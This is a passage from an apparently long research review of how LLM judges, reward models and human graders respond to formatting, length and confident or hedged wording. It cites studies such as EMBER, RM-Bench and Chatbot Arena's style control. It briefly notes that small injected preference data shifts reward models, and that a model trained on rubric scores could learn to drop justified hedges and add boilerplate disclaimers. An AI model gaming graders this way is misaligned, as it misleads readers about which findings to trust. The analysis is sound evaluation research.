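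The gains also depended on the material. On a second benchmark, where one answer is plainly better and the other only looks attractive, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%, but the combined version lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Recording a tie when two verdicts differ always loses a point on this benchmark, because a tie is never the right answer.

The combined version is the closest of these to rubric grading, but the judge scored the five criteria and then gave a separate overall verdict, which it could base on anything. A typical report benchmark has no such verdict. Soumik recommends either telling judges to ignore formatting or removing it before grading, but these tests included neither. Another option is to correct the scores afterwards, as *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) does for one judge's sensitivity to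 formatting.

### Which features have researchers tested separately?

A markdown answer can differ from plain prose in five or six ways at once, so Soumik's scores don't show which of these differences the judges like. In an earlier paper, *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made the first careful attempt to separate them. They collected model answers that contained a particular feature, then made a second version of each with only that feature removed. They made 200 pairs for each feature and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo and six reward models to compare.

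The bold-text comparison isolates the effect of formatting very well, because removing bold leaves every word in place. Lists are harder to test, because removing the list formatting may leave a string of fragments that reads worse than a paragraph written as prose, and a judge could reasonably mark it down.

GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs and the version with a list in about 76%, counting a tie as half a win. On Soumik's scale these are +0.79 and about +0.5, far above GPT-4o's +0.10 for markdown as a whole. The comparison is rough because the questions and edits were different, but it suggests that an old measurement of one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for a newer model, even from the same developer.

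Zhang and colleagues also showed how easily a reward model picks up such a preference. They trained one on data from which they had removed every example with lists, and it chose lists 51% of the time. After they added pairs that favoured lists, which made up 0.7% of the data, it chose them 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs that favoured bold text raised its preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

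In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested smaller changes, altering only the blank lines, spacing or indentation of student essays, which four LLM judges scored from 1 to 6. The judges gave the expected score in only 35–53% of cases, depending on the change, but in just 37.5% of cases for exact duplicates. Most of the apparent effect of layout could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

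One of the three layout changes may have affected the judges' scores more than duplication did. With that change, the scores were off by 1.3 points on average, compared with 0.8 for the duplicates. Each test used ten essays, so even this difference is uncertain, and the study doesn't say whether the scores went up or down.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) compares a plain answer with an otherwise identical one that has a single bullet mark in front. It notes that the measured preference depends on the length of the text after the bullet. The plain version always came first, so the result may include a position effect.

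| Feature | Tested alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | Yes, by Zhang and colleagues | Chosen in 89.5% of pairs by GPT-4 Turbo and 37.5–99.25% by reward models |
| Lists | Yes, by Zhang and colleagues and by Bharadwaj and colleagues | Chosen in about 76% of pairs by GPT-4 Turbo, 50–93.5% by Zhang's reward models and 89.5% by Bharadwaj's models |
| Blank lines, spacing, indentation | Yes, by Dev and colleagues | Scores unstable, direction unknown |
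| Headings | No | – |
| Tables | No | – |
| Number of bullet points | No | – |

The features in the bottom half of the table matter most in a long report. A 7,000-word report is hard to use without headings, which a 300-word answer rarely needs. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), an observational study of peer review, links tables and equations in papers to higher marks for novelty and contribution. But papers with more results have more to put in tables, so the tables themselves may not have raised the marks.

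### Can formatting outweigh content?

In the tests above, the two versions have the same content, so even a slight preference for formatting can decide the verdict. A harder test gives the better formatting to the worse answer. *RM-Bench* (2024) did this with nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

The benchmark also separates formatting from length. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each answer has a concise plain-text version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed markdown version. Comparing the two detailed versions shows the effect of markdown, and comparing the two plain-text versions shows the effect of detail. The second comparison doesn't isolate padding, since a detailed answer usually contains more information.

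Those reward models date from 2024 and gave each answer a single overall score. An LLM judge that checks a criterion against a cited passage is much harder to sway with formatting. Zhang and colleagues' results give this some support. One of their reward models scores several qualities separately, and it had no preference for lists (50.5%), although it chose bold text in 98% of pairs. They also found that format preferences were weaker in a large set of GPT-4 ratings that scored helpfulness, honesty and two other qualities separately than in data with one general verdict. Separate criteria may therefore help, but the preference for bold text shows they don't remove the problem.

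### From short answers to long reports

The scores in pairwise tests measure how consistently a judge prefers one version, not how much better the judge thinks it is. Suppose a judge would always rate a markdown answer 8.1 out of 10 and the same answer in prose 8.0. It would choose markdown in every pair, and its style bias would be +1. If it had to score each answer alone in whole numbers, both would get 8, so the markdown would not raise the score.

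The opposite could also happen. A judge grading a report on 20 criteria has 20 chances to be swayed by formatting, and a slight influence might be enough to make the judge pass a criterion that is nearly met. If each criterion is worth 5 points, as in the earlier example, one wrong verdict per report could change a ranking.

Layout may also matter more in a 30-page report than in a 300-word answer, because the judge can more easily overlook a passage. A heading such as "Effects on small suppliers" could help the judge find the passage, but it could also lead the judge to give credit without noticing that the section has almost no content.

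There is little evidence from longer texts. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), edits to a research paper's presentation raised an AI reviewer's score from 3 to 6 out of 10 without adding any results. But the edits changed both the structure and the wording, which made stronger claims of novelty, so the gain can't be credited to formatting.

In *The Format is the Filter* (2026), judges compared a curated and a random group of responses with a reference. Adjusting for length and markdown changed the difference in win rate between the groups by only about one percentage point, which suggests that length and formatting explain little of that difference. It doesn't show that formatting has little effect on scores in general. If the two groups contained about the same amount of markdown, the adjustment would have changed little even if the judges strongly preferred markdown.

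The judges are also older models. Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, and Dev and colleagues' judges are also from 2025 or earlier. Developers have since replaced most of these models, and nobody has run a comparable formatting test on the newer judges in Wang and colleagues' study. The bias could easily be smaller now, but someone would need to rerun the 50 pairs to find out.

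### When does a table deserve the points?

Suppose a report compares five suppliers on price, delivery time, warranty and defect rate. In prose, the 20 values fill a long paragraph, and a reader has to search it for one supplier's warranty. A table makes the report better because the reader can find the warranty in a second or two.

Formatting can also make a text worse. If a writer splits "prices rose because two suppliers closed" into one bullet about prices and another about closures, the reader no longer learns that the closures caused the price rise. Bharadwaj and colleagues also say that lists can fail to convey arguments that need prose.

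Whether the table should earn extra points depends on the criterion. The paragraph and the table both meet "Compares the suppliers' warranties" equally well, but only the table may meet "Presents the comparison so that a reader can use it easily." Some graders reward visual variety directly. *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) has a model score an image of the finished page partly on its use of diverse visual forms such as tables, callouts and charts. The benchmark's designers intended reports to gain points this way, whether or not the variety helps readers.

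To separate merit from bias, an experimenter needs to know what score each version deserves. For criteria about content, experts can read both versions slowly and decide which criteria each one meets. Suppose the 20-criterion report meets 12 criteria and so deserves 60 points. If the judge overlooks one answer in a dense paragraph, the prose version gets 55. If the version with a table gets 65, then 5 points of the 10-point gain correct the oversight and the other 5 are inflation. Without the experts' verdicts, the experimenter could mistake the whole gain for bias or for the benefit of a clearer layout.

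For criteria about ease of reading, the best evidence is how well people can use the text. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), sixteen people each read two legal judgments of about 14,000 Chinese characters, one in an ordinary PDF reader and one in a new interface, with the order and the pairing varied between groups. They answered five questions about each judgment, marked from 0 to 2, and the researchers recorded the time taken. The same design would work for comparing two versions of a report. If people find the answers faster in the version with tables, that version deserves a higher mark for readability but not for depth of analysis.

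An experimenter could test the judge more directly with a decoy table that has the right column headings but "varies" or "depends on the contract" in most of the cells. If the judge then marks "compares the suppliers' warranties" as met, it is giving credit for how the table looks, because the table doesn't compare the warranties.

The versions also have to match in content. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) uses a separate checker that rejects an edit if it changes the strength of a claim, a number, a citation or the evidence. A check like this is essential for tables, because turning a paragraph into a table tends to drop qualifications that don't fit in a cell.

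One experiment could test headings, tables and bullet points together. With each feature either present or absent, every report has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, so 30 reports give 240 texts to grade. The effect of headings is the average score of the 120 texts with them minus the average of the 120 without, and the effects of tables and bullets are calculated the same way. If repeated gradings vary by about 4 points, as Wang and colleagues estimated for their judge, grading noise alone would leave a margin of about 1 point on each effect. That is precise enough to detect an inflation of 2 or 3 points, though the margin would be wider if formatting helped some reports much more than others. Grading the 240 texts would take about a quarter of the work that each of Wang and colleagues' judges did in the main study.

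## Does a confident tone score better than a hedged one?

LLM judges usually score hedged text lower than the same text stated plainly. They don't reliably give extra credit for emphatic wording, and in one large test they slightly preferred plain wording. A confident tone therefore helps mainly by avoiding the penalty for hedging. The evidence comes from short answers, job interviews and scientific papers. No experiment seems to have tested hedging in long reports graded against a list of specific criteria yet.

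### One finding in three tones

A report on energy policy might state the same finding in any of these ways:

| Tone | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The subsidy raised solar installations by 12%. |
| Hedged | The subsidy probably raised solar installations by 12%. |
| Emphatic | The subsidy undoubtedly raised solar installations by 12%. |

"Undoubtedly" is a strengthener, a word or phrase that expresses certainty. All three sentences meet the criterion "States the subsidy's effect on installations", so an exact grader would give them the same points, even if the evidence supports only the hedged one.

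### Adding hedges and strengtheners to finished answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether expressing confidence or doubt in an answer changes a judge's verdict. Its question-answering part has 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, of which 1,691 are correct and 309 incorrect. GPT-4o made two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener and one with a hedge, without otherwise changing the meaning. It used the 20 strengtheners and 20 hedges that language models use most, the most common being "I am confident" and "I'm not sure". The researchers checked these versions and had to edit only about 2% of them.

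Five LLM judges then saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and marked that version correct or incorrect. This task is close to checking a single rubric criterion.

The instruction-following part has 823 instructions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and the judges had to pick the correct one. Each response could be neutral, hedged or emphatic, which makes nine combinations. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

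The verdict switch rate compares these verdicts with the ones on the neutral versions:

switch rate = % of verdicts that went from right to wrong + % that went from wrong to right

The table gives the rate for GPT-4's 844 correct answers and for pairs of responses in which only the correct one had an added phrase.

| Judge | Answers, emphatic | Answers, hedged | Responses, emphatic | Responses, hedged |
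|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.1% | 47.4% | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.2% | 4.2% | 6.2% | 16.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 19.8% | 3.0% | 5.6% |

Most of the changed judgments went against the answer with the added phrase. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers when they were worded neutrally, 91.2% when they were emphatic and only 73.7% when they were hedged. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of the hedged answers (88.5%) than of the neutral ones (86.5%).

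In instruction following, all five judges preferred neutral wording to emphatic wording, and emphatic wording to hedged. GPT-4o picked the correct response in 93.3% of pairs when both responses were neutral. This fell to 90.9% when the correct response was emphatic, with words like "undoubtedly" added, and to 88.3% when it was hedged.

The judge, Llama-3-8B, also rejected more incorrect answers when they were hedged: 87.2% of GPT-4's wrong answers, compared with 46.8% in neutral wording. Hedges seem to have made the judge stricter with both right and wrong answers.

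A penalty like GPT-4o's could noticeably lower a report's score. GPT-4o rejected about one in five of the correct answers it had accepted in neutral form (19.4 out of 92.7) when they were hedged. If three of the 12 criteria met by the earlier example's 1,000-word report depended on hedged sentences, the report's expected loss would be about 3 points (3 × 0.21 × 5). Hedging can also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model won 58.6% of comparisons with a weaker one, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's output.

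But some of EMBER's hedges are much stronger than "probably". "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" and "seems unlikely" make up about 21% of all its hedges. A judge could reasonably read the first two as declining to answer, and the third could reverse the meaning of the text. Reports more often use phrases such as "the evidence suggests", so the benchmark may overstate the penalty for hedging in a report. The five judges date from 2024 or earlier.

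Nine people, three for each tone, did the same task as the judges on 100 answers. They gave the right verdict 87.3% of the time for both neutral and emphatic answers, and 87.0% for hedged ones. The sample is too small to detect a difference of a few points, but a penalty as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up.

### Hedged answers in job interviews

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested hedges that sound more natural, such as "I think" and "it seems". They wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions for software engineers. Seven language models graded 20 simulated interviews in each tone. Each interview had ten randomly chosen questions, and the models scored every answer from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth.

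The hedged answers averaged 2.61 and the confident ones 3.28. The gap of 0.67 is about 17% of the scale's four-point range. The hedged answers scored about 20% lower than the confident ones. The paper's abstract gives the penalty as 25.6%, which is the gap as a share of the hedged score.

All seven models preferred the confident answers. The gap was about 0.4 for the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and 1.3 for Llama 3.3-70B. The paper gives two gaps for Microsoft's Phi-4, 1.03 and 0.53, and only the smaller one fits the overall average.

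The hedged and confident answers were meant to have identical content, but some of the published examples don't. In an answer about juggling several projects, both candidates talk about prioritizing by urgency and impact, but only the confident one mentions task management tools. The grading scale rewards good examples, so the confident answer may deserve a slightly higher score. The models described 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones as lacking detail. Kharchenko and colleagues take this as a sign that the level of detail was similar, but the hedged answers could also have had a little less. The effect of tone alone is therefore probably smaller than 0.67.

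Telling the models not to penalize hedging reduced the average gap only from 0.67 to 0.60. Adding worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.52. Further training reduced the gap more, from an average of 0.55 to 0.23, but the researchers could train only five of the models, and these had started with smaller gaps.

### Whole papers and newer judges

The test closest to long reports used scientific papers. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version, with instructions to keep the evidence, the scope of the claims and the length unchanged. Six LLM reviewers then scored each version separately from 1 to 10.

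| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average score, confident | Average score, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Every reviewer scored the confident versions higher on average, by 0.1 to 0.8 points, though many pairs tied. Even a small gap can change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold. With the threshold at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hedged one for 21.0% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. The reviews also commented more favorably on the methodology and theory of the confident versions, although neither had changed. This looks like the halo effect described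 earlier.

The hedged rewrite changed the number of hedges far more than the confident rewrite did. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, or roughly 10, 6 and 95 hedges in a 7,000-word report. The comparison therefore mostly measures the effect of adding many hedges.

As in EMBER, hedges lowered scores more than strengtheners raised them. The hedged versions scored significantly lower than the original papers with all six reviewers, but the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two, GPT-5.5 and Gemma3. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed the hedges and strengtheners separately, using three of the reviewers. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing strengtheners had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and adding them to the hedged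 versions didn't reliably raise scores.

If rubric judges behave the same way, deleting the occasional "probably" from a plainly written report would raise its score only slightly, while a writer who hedges every other sentence could gain much more by cutting hedges.

The hedged versions may also differ slightly in content. They scored 0.895 on an automatic measure of factual consistency, where 1 is best, while the confident versions scored 0.965. Removing the hedges and strengtheners raised the hedged versions' score to 0.935, so those phrases account for part of the difference, but perhaps not all.

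### Errors that people miss in assertive text

In EMBER, people barely reacted to tone, but they had the correct answer in front of them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied people who had to find errors without a correct answer to check against. The researchers had five language models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, a hidden instruction told the model to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively, while others had no instruction about tone.

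Crowdworkers marked whether each output contained a factual error, and could use Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers marked a sample of 300 outputs more carefully themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Instruction | Outputs that crowdworkers marked as wrong | Outputs that the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
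| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive outputs, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. In outputs written without an instruction on tone, the crowdworkers marked about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did. At that rate, they would have marked about 5% of the assertive outputs as wrong, but they marked only 2.2%.

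The instructions changed more than the outputs' tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. This is why the comparison with the researchers' count matters. The researchers' figures are imprecise because their sample included only about 60 outputs for each instruction, but the gap between the two counts is still much wider for assertive text than for cautious text.

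A separate group of crowdworkers rated how assertive the outputs were, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores. Hosking and colleagues point out that an assertive tone could raise the quality score, but people may also find an answer more assertive because it is good.

Missed errors matter most for rubric criteria that require something to be absent. A report passes "Contains no factual errors" whenever the grader fails to find one, so assertive wording could raise its score by hiding mistakes. EMBER's LLM judges had a reference answer to compare with, and confident wording didn't make them more likely to accept wrong answers. A rubric that states the expected figure should give a human grader similar protection.

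### Why a justified hedge is part of the content

Deleting a hedge can make a report less accurate without changing any of its facts. Suppose a report makes ten claims like the one about the subsidy, and each has a 70% chance of being true. A reader takes "probably" to mean about 70% and a flat statement to mean 100%. If seven of the claims turn out to be true, the Brier score shows how far the stated confidence was from the truth. It is the average of

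(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and a lower score is better.

| Wording | Probability the reader infers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 70% | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21 |
| flat statement | 100% | (7 × 0² + 3 × 1²) / 10 = 0.30 |
| "may or may not" | 50% | (7 × 0.5² + 3 × 0.5²) / 10 = 0.25 |

All three versions of the report make the same ten claims, but the hedged version is the most accurate. Without the hedges, a reader would rely on the three false claims as firmly as on the seven true ones. A government that extended the subsidy nationwide because of the unhedged statement might see very little effect.

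Too much hedging also misleads. One of EMBER's examples is "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53." The answer is certain, so the hedge makes a correct response less useful. A judge asked about helpfulness would have good reason to mark it down, but EMBER's judges only had to say which response was correct. EMBER added hedges whether or not the answer was in doubt, so it can't show how judges treat justified hedges.

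A judge that sees only the report and the rubric often can't tell which hedges the evidence supports. Telling it to ignore all hedges can hide real differences in how much a writer claims to know. Kharchenko and colleagues gave their graders an example of two interview answers that should get the same rating. One candidate researched the company and "learned about your recent expansion", while the other believes they "saw something about a recent expansion". The second candidate claims to know less, and an interviewer might want the rating to reflect that. Rewriting every report in a neutral tone before grading would remove the same kind of difference.

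Conventions for expressing confidence also differ between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of the phrases GPT-4o used in Japanese to express certainty or uncertainty were hedges or other weakeners, while in Mandarin 80% were strengtheners. A judge with a fixed penalty for hedging might therefore mark a Japanese report down for following the norms of its language.

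### Criteria that reward hedging

Some criteria instead favor hedged reports. The small rubric from Sharma and colleagues, described earlier, deducts 4 points for blanket statements without citations. A writer could avoid the penalty by adding a source, or by changing "Social media harms teenagers" to "Social media may harm some teenagers". The hedged version is safer, but the report still has no evidence for it.

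A rubric can also award points for caveats directly. Suppose one of the 20 criteria in the earlier example is "Acknowledges the limits of the evidence", worth 5 points. Either of these sentences could meet it:

- "These findings should be interpreted with caution, as the available data may be incomplete."
- "The 12% estimate compares two regions, and electricity prices also rose faster in the region with the subsidy."

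The first sentence would fit almost any report, while the second gives a specific reason to doubt this estimate. A judge that checks only whether the report has a caveat would give both 5 points. A criterion such as "Expresses appropriate confidence" has the same problem, because a judge that can't check the evidence may look for words like "likely" instead.

A criterion that rewards a general disclaimer encourages unhelpful reports when the judge also penalizes hedged findings. With GPT-4o's penalty, hedging three findings would lower the score by an expected 3 points, while one general disclaimer would raise it by 5. A report would therefore score best by stating every finding flatly and putting the disclaimer at the end. Readers couldn't tell which findings to doubt, and a model trained on these scores could learn to write this way every time.

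A more specific criterion would help, such as "Says that the 12% estimate may partly reflect rising electricity prices." A judge can check this against the text, and a general disclaimer would not satisfy it. But the rubric's author has to know about the weakness in advance, which takes more expertise than asking for a caveat. A second criterion could deduct points if the report presents the 12% as certain. A report that opens with "The subsidy undoubtedly raised solar installations by 12%" would then lose points even if it mentions electricity prices near the end.

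## Do human graders respond to length and presentation in the same way?

People also tend to give higher marks to longer and better-formatted texts. The evidence comes mainly from student essays, votes on chatbot answers and professionals' comparisons of finished work. Most studies compare texts that also differ in content, so it is harder to tell how much presentation itself raises the marks.

### The argument over the SAT essay

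In 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, a US college entrance test. Two graders each gave the essay a single mark from 1 to 6, and the College Board added the marks together. Les Perelman of MIT soon objected that the graders were rewarding length. Salon (2005) reported that he had looked at more than 50 sample essays and could predict the score from length alone over 90% of the time. The shortest essays, about 100 words, got a 1 and the longest, about 400, got a 6, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Obfuscate Your Way to the Top*.

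In *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, the College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw replied with a larger sample of 2,820 essays from the first three sittings. They found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, so length accounted for 39% of the variation in scores. Each extra 100 words was associated with about 1.3 more points on the combined scale of 2 to 12. This correlation is strong but much weaker than the one Perelman found. He had used essays meant for training graders, which probably included more very good and very bad examples than an ordinary exam would produce.

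The study also tested whether an essay gains from looking long. Essays that reached the second page averaged 7.4 points and the others 5.3. Adjusting for word count shrank the gap from 2.1 points to 0.7. Handwriting and spacing affect how much paper the same number of words fills, so the remaining 0.7 may be a reward for appearance. It may also reflect errors by the temporary staff who counted the words. When two of them counted the same essay, their totals were within two words of each other only 77% of the time.

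Essays with five paragraphs had the highest average score, but the number of paragraphs made almost no difference among essays of the same length.

### Do abler writers simply write more?

Essay length correlates much more strongly with the essay mark than with writing skill measured in another way. In Kobrin and colleagues' data, word count had a correlation of 0.42 with the score for the whole writing section, which also includes 49 multiple-choice questions. Because the section score includes the essay mark, the correlation with the multiple-choice part alone is probably lower. These figures only partly support the usual defence of the graders, which is that good writers write more in 25 minutes, so their essays are both longer and better.

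Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, tested the defence more directly. They used 2,389 essays by students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to answer a question from the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. Trained graders at ETS, the company that runs the test, marked the essays from 0 to 5. The researchers estimated each student's proficiency from four things: an English grade, a reading test, a listening test and the student's opinion of their own writing. They then fitted

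mark = β₁ × length + β₂ × proficiency + other factors + error

with mark, length and proficiency all measured in standard deviations. The other factors were country, gender, cognitive ability and time of testing.

Adding proficiency to the formula lowered β₁, the coefficient for length, from 0.59 to 0.41. The gain associated with 100 extra words fell from 0.52 marks to 0.36. Proficiency therefore explains about a third of the link between length and marks. Length explained 24% of the variation in marks beyond what proficiency explained.

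The remaining 0.41 probably overstates the graders' bias. None of the four measures tests writing, so two students with the same estimated proficiency could still differ a lot as writers. The marking guide also calls for well-developed ideas with specific examples, which take more words to write.

Fleckenstein and colleagues then asked 84 trainee teachers to grade nine essays each. They chose short, medium and long essays at each ETS mark of 2, 3 and 4, so that length and mark were unrelated. The trainees graded the short essays higher, at an average of 3.11 compared with 2.70 for the long ones. The difference was largest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

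This looks like a bias against length, but it could also mean that the trainees ignored length and the ETS graders rewarded it. In that case, a short essay would have needed better content than a long one to get the same ETS mark, so the trainees would have scored the short essay higher. The sample was also unusual, because only 15 of the 1,308 essays the researchers could choose from were long essays with a mark of 2.

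Neither study compared two versions of the same essay. Kobrin and colleagues recommended making that comparison, using essays with the same examples that differ only in length.

Experience may not make graders less sensitive to length. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which experienced graders' marks were slightly more closely related to length than novices' marks were. They also cite a study of primary school writing in which length correlated at 0.62 with marks for content but only 0.09 with marks for grammar and spelling. That pattern fits either explanation, since a longer text can hold more content but need not be better spelled.

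### How automated scoring inherited length

ETS also scores essays with a program called e-rater. Developers of such programs measure features of an essay, such as word count and number of errors, and choose the weights that best predict human marks. If long essays tend to get high marks, word count gets a positive weight, whatever the human graders' reasons were. In one analysis that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, a formula using only word count and its square explained 53% of the variation in human marks.

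Chodorow and Burstein (2004), in *Beyond Essay Length*, found that an early version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human marks that length had not already explained. They found that a later version did significantly better, so it must have picked up other qualities that graders cared about. It may still have rewarded length, since Fleckenstein and colleagues cite evidence from American school tests that standard e-rater models gave length even more weight than human graders did.

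A program can do this simply because it measures everything else imperfectly. Suppose the human graders ignore length and mark only quality, and that quality has a correlation of 0.36 with length. (Fleckenstein and colleagues found this figure for proficiency.) Suppose also that the program's measure of quality has a correlation of 0.71 with true quality, and that its errors are unrelated to length. In the formula that best predicts the human marks, the weight on length is then

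(0.36 − 0.71² × 0.36) / (1 − (0.71 × 0.36)²) ≈ 0.19

The program would score an essay 0.19 standard deviations higher if it were one standard deviation longer, even though the graders gave no credit for length. Padding would therefore raise the program's score. The regression on the TOEFL essays has the same problem, because length may reflect skill that the proficiency measure missed.

### Votes on chatbot answers

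Chatbot Arena, the voting website described earlier, turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of models. Developers care about this ranking, and Zhang and colleagues warn that models can exploit a taste for lists, bold text or emojis to climb it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It has three steps:

1. Give each model a strength β, and assume that model A beats model B with probability σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A regression finds the strengths that best fit the votes.
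2. For each pair of answers, count the tokens, headings, bold elements and lists. Express each difference as a share of the total, (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), and put the results on a common scale. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 before scaling, but answers of 520 and 500 differ by only 0.02.
3. Add these four differences to the formula, each with its own coefficient γ, so that the probability becomes σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄). Fit the strengths and the coefficients together, and rank the models by the new strengths.

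The first published coefficients were:

| Feature | All four features in the formula | Length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If the common scale is standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer would win 56% of votes instead of 50%, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only 50.8%. The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when LMSYS left length out, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

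Formatting still affected some models' rankings. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when LMSYS controlled for formatting alone. With both controls, Claude 3 Opus ranked 10th and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th.

Because the formula includes each model's strength, a model that writes long answers and is better at everything doesn't by itself create a length effect. But a model's longer answers may also be better than its shorter ones. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove credit the answer deserved.

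These coefficients describe votes from 2024, and the site, now called Arena, has since changed its methods. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site also began correcting for two biases unrelated to style. In votes collected during ordinary chats, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using.

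For questions that need a web search, however, Arena made the ranking without style control the default in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. It planned to study the difference. Answers based on web searches are closer to research reports than most chatbot answers are, so the coefficients in the table may be a poor guide to how people grade reports.

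Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that users of the company's own chat application strongly preferred longer answers in a similar vote. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These figures are unadjusted, so some of the difference may come from better models writing longer answers.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and the model. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but it can't rule out other differences between the answers. If so, people reward signs of effort that aren't part of the text.

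### Professionals comparing finished work

Most of Scale AI's votes concerned everyday conversation. Professionals who study a long document might care less about how it looks. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), collected tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, professionals in the relevant field compared AI models' work with a human expert's. The work included reports, spreadsheets and slides, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The graders weren't told who had produced each piece of work, though a model's style sometimes revealed it.

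Presentation still affected how professionals judged the work. They most often rejected GPT-5's work for formatting errors, although GPT-5 had the fewest problems with following instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, with its work rated as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. GPT-5 led on plain text, and Claude led on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides.

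Plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the two models' strengths by file type may partly reflect subject matter. Many of the formatting errors were also real defects. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and a reader who can't make out a figure has good reason to mark the document down. The results therefore don't show that professionals preferred an attractive document to a correct one.

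Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to turn its files into images and inspect the layout. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate, as judged by the professionals, rose 5 percentage points. The prompt also told it to check its work for correctness and avoid wordiness, so better formatting may account for only part of the gain.

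These results show that professionals penalise broken layout. GDPval didn't test whether they would also give extra credit for headings or tables in a report that is already easy to read. Its graders gave an overall preference, so a document could lose the whole comparison because of a layout fault. Under a rubric, it should lose only the presentation points for the same fault.

### People and LLM judges on the same texts

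In the direct comparisons described earlier, markdown and hedges influenced people less than they influenced some LLM judges, but people's preference for lists was about as strong as that of reward models. The essay studies and the Arena votes can't show whether people are more biased than LLM judges, because the two groups graded different texts.

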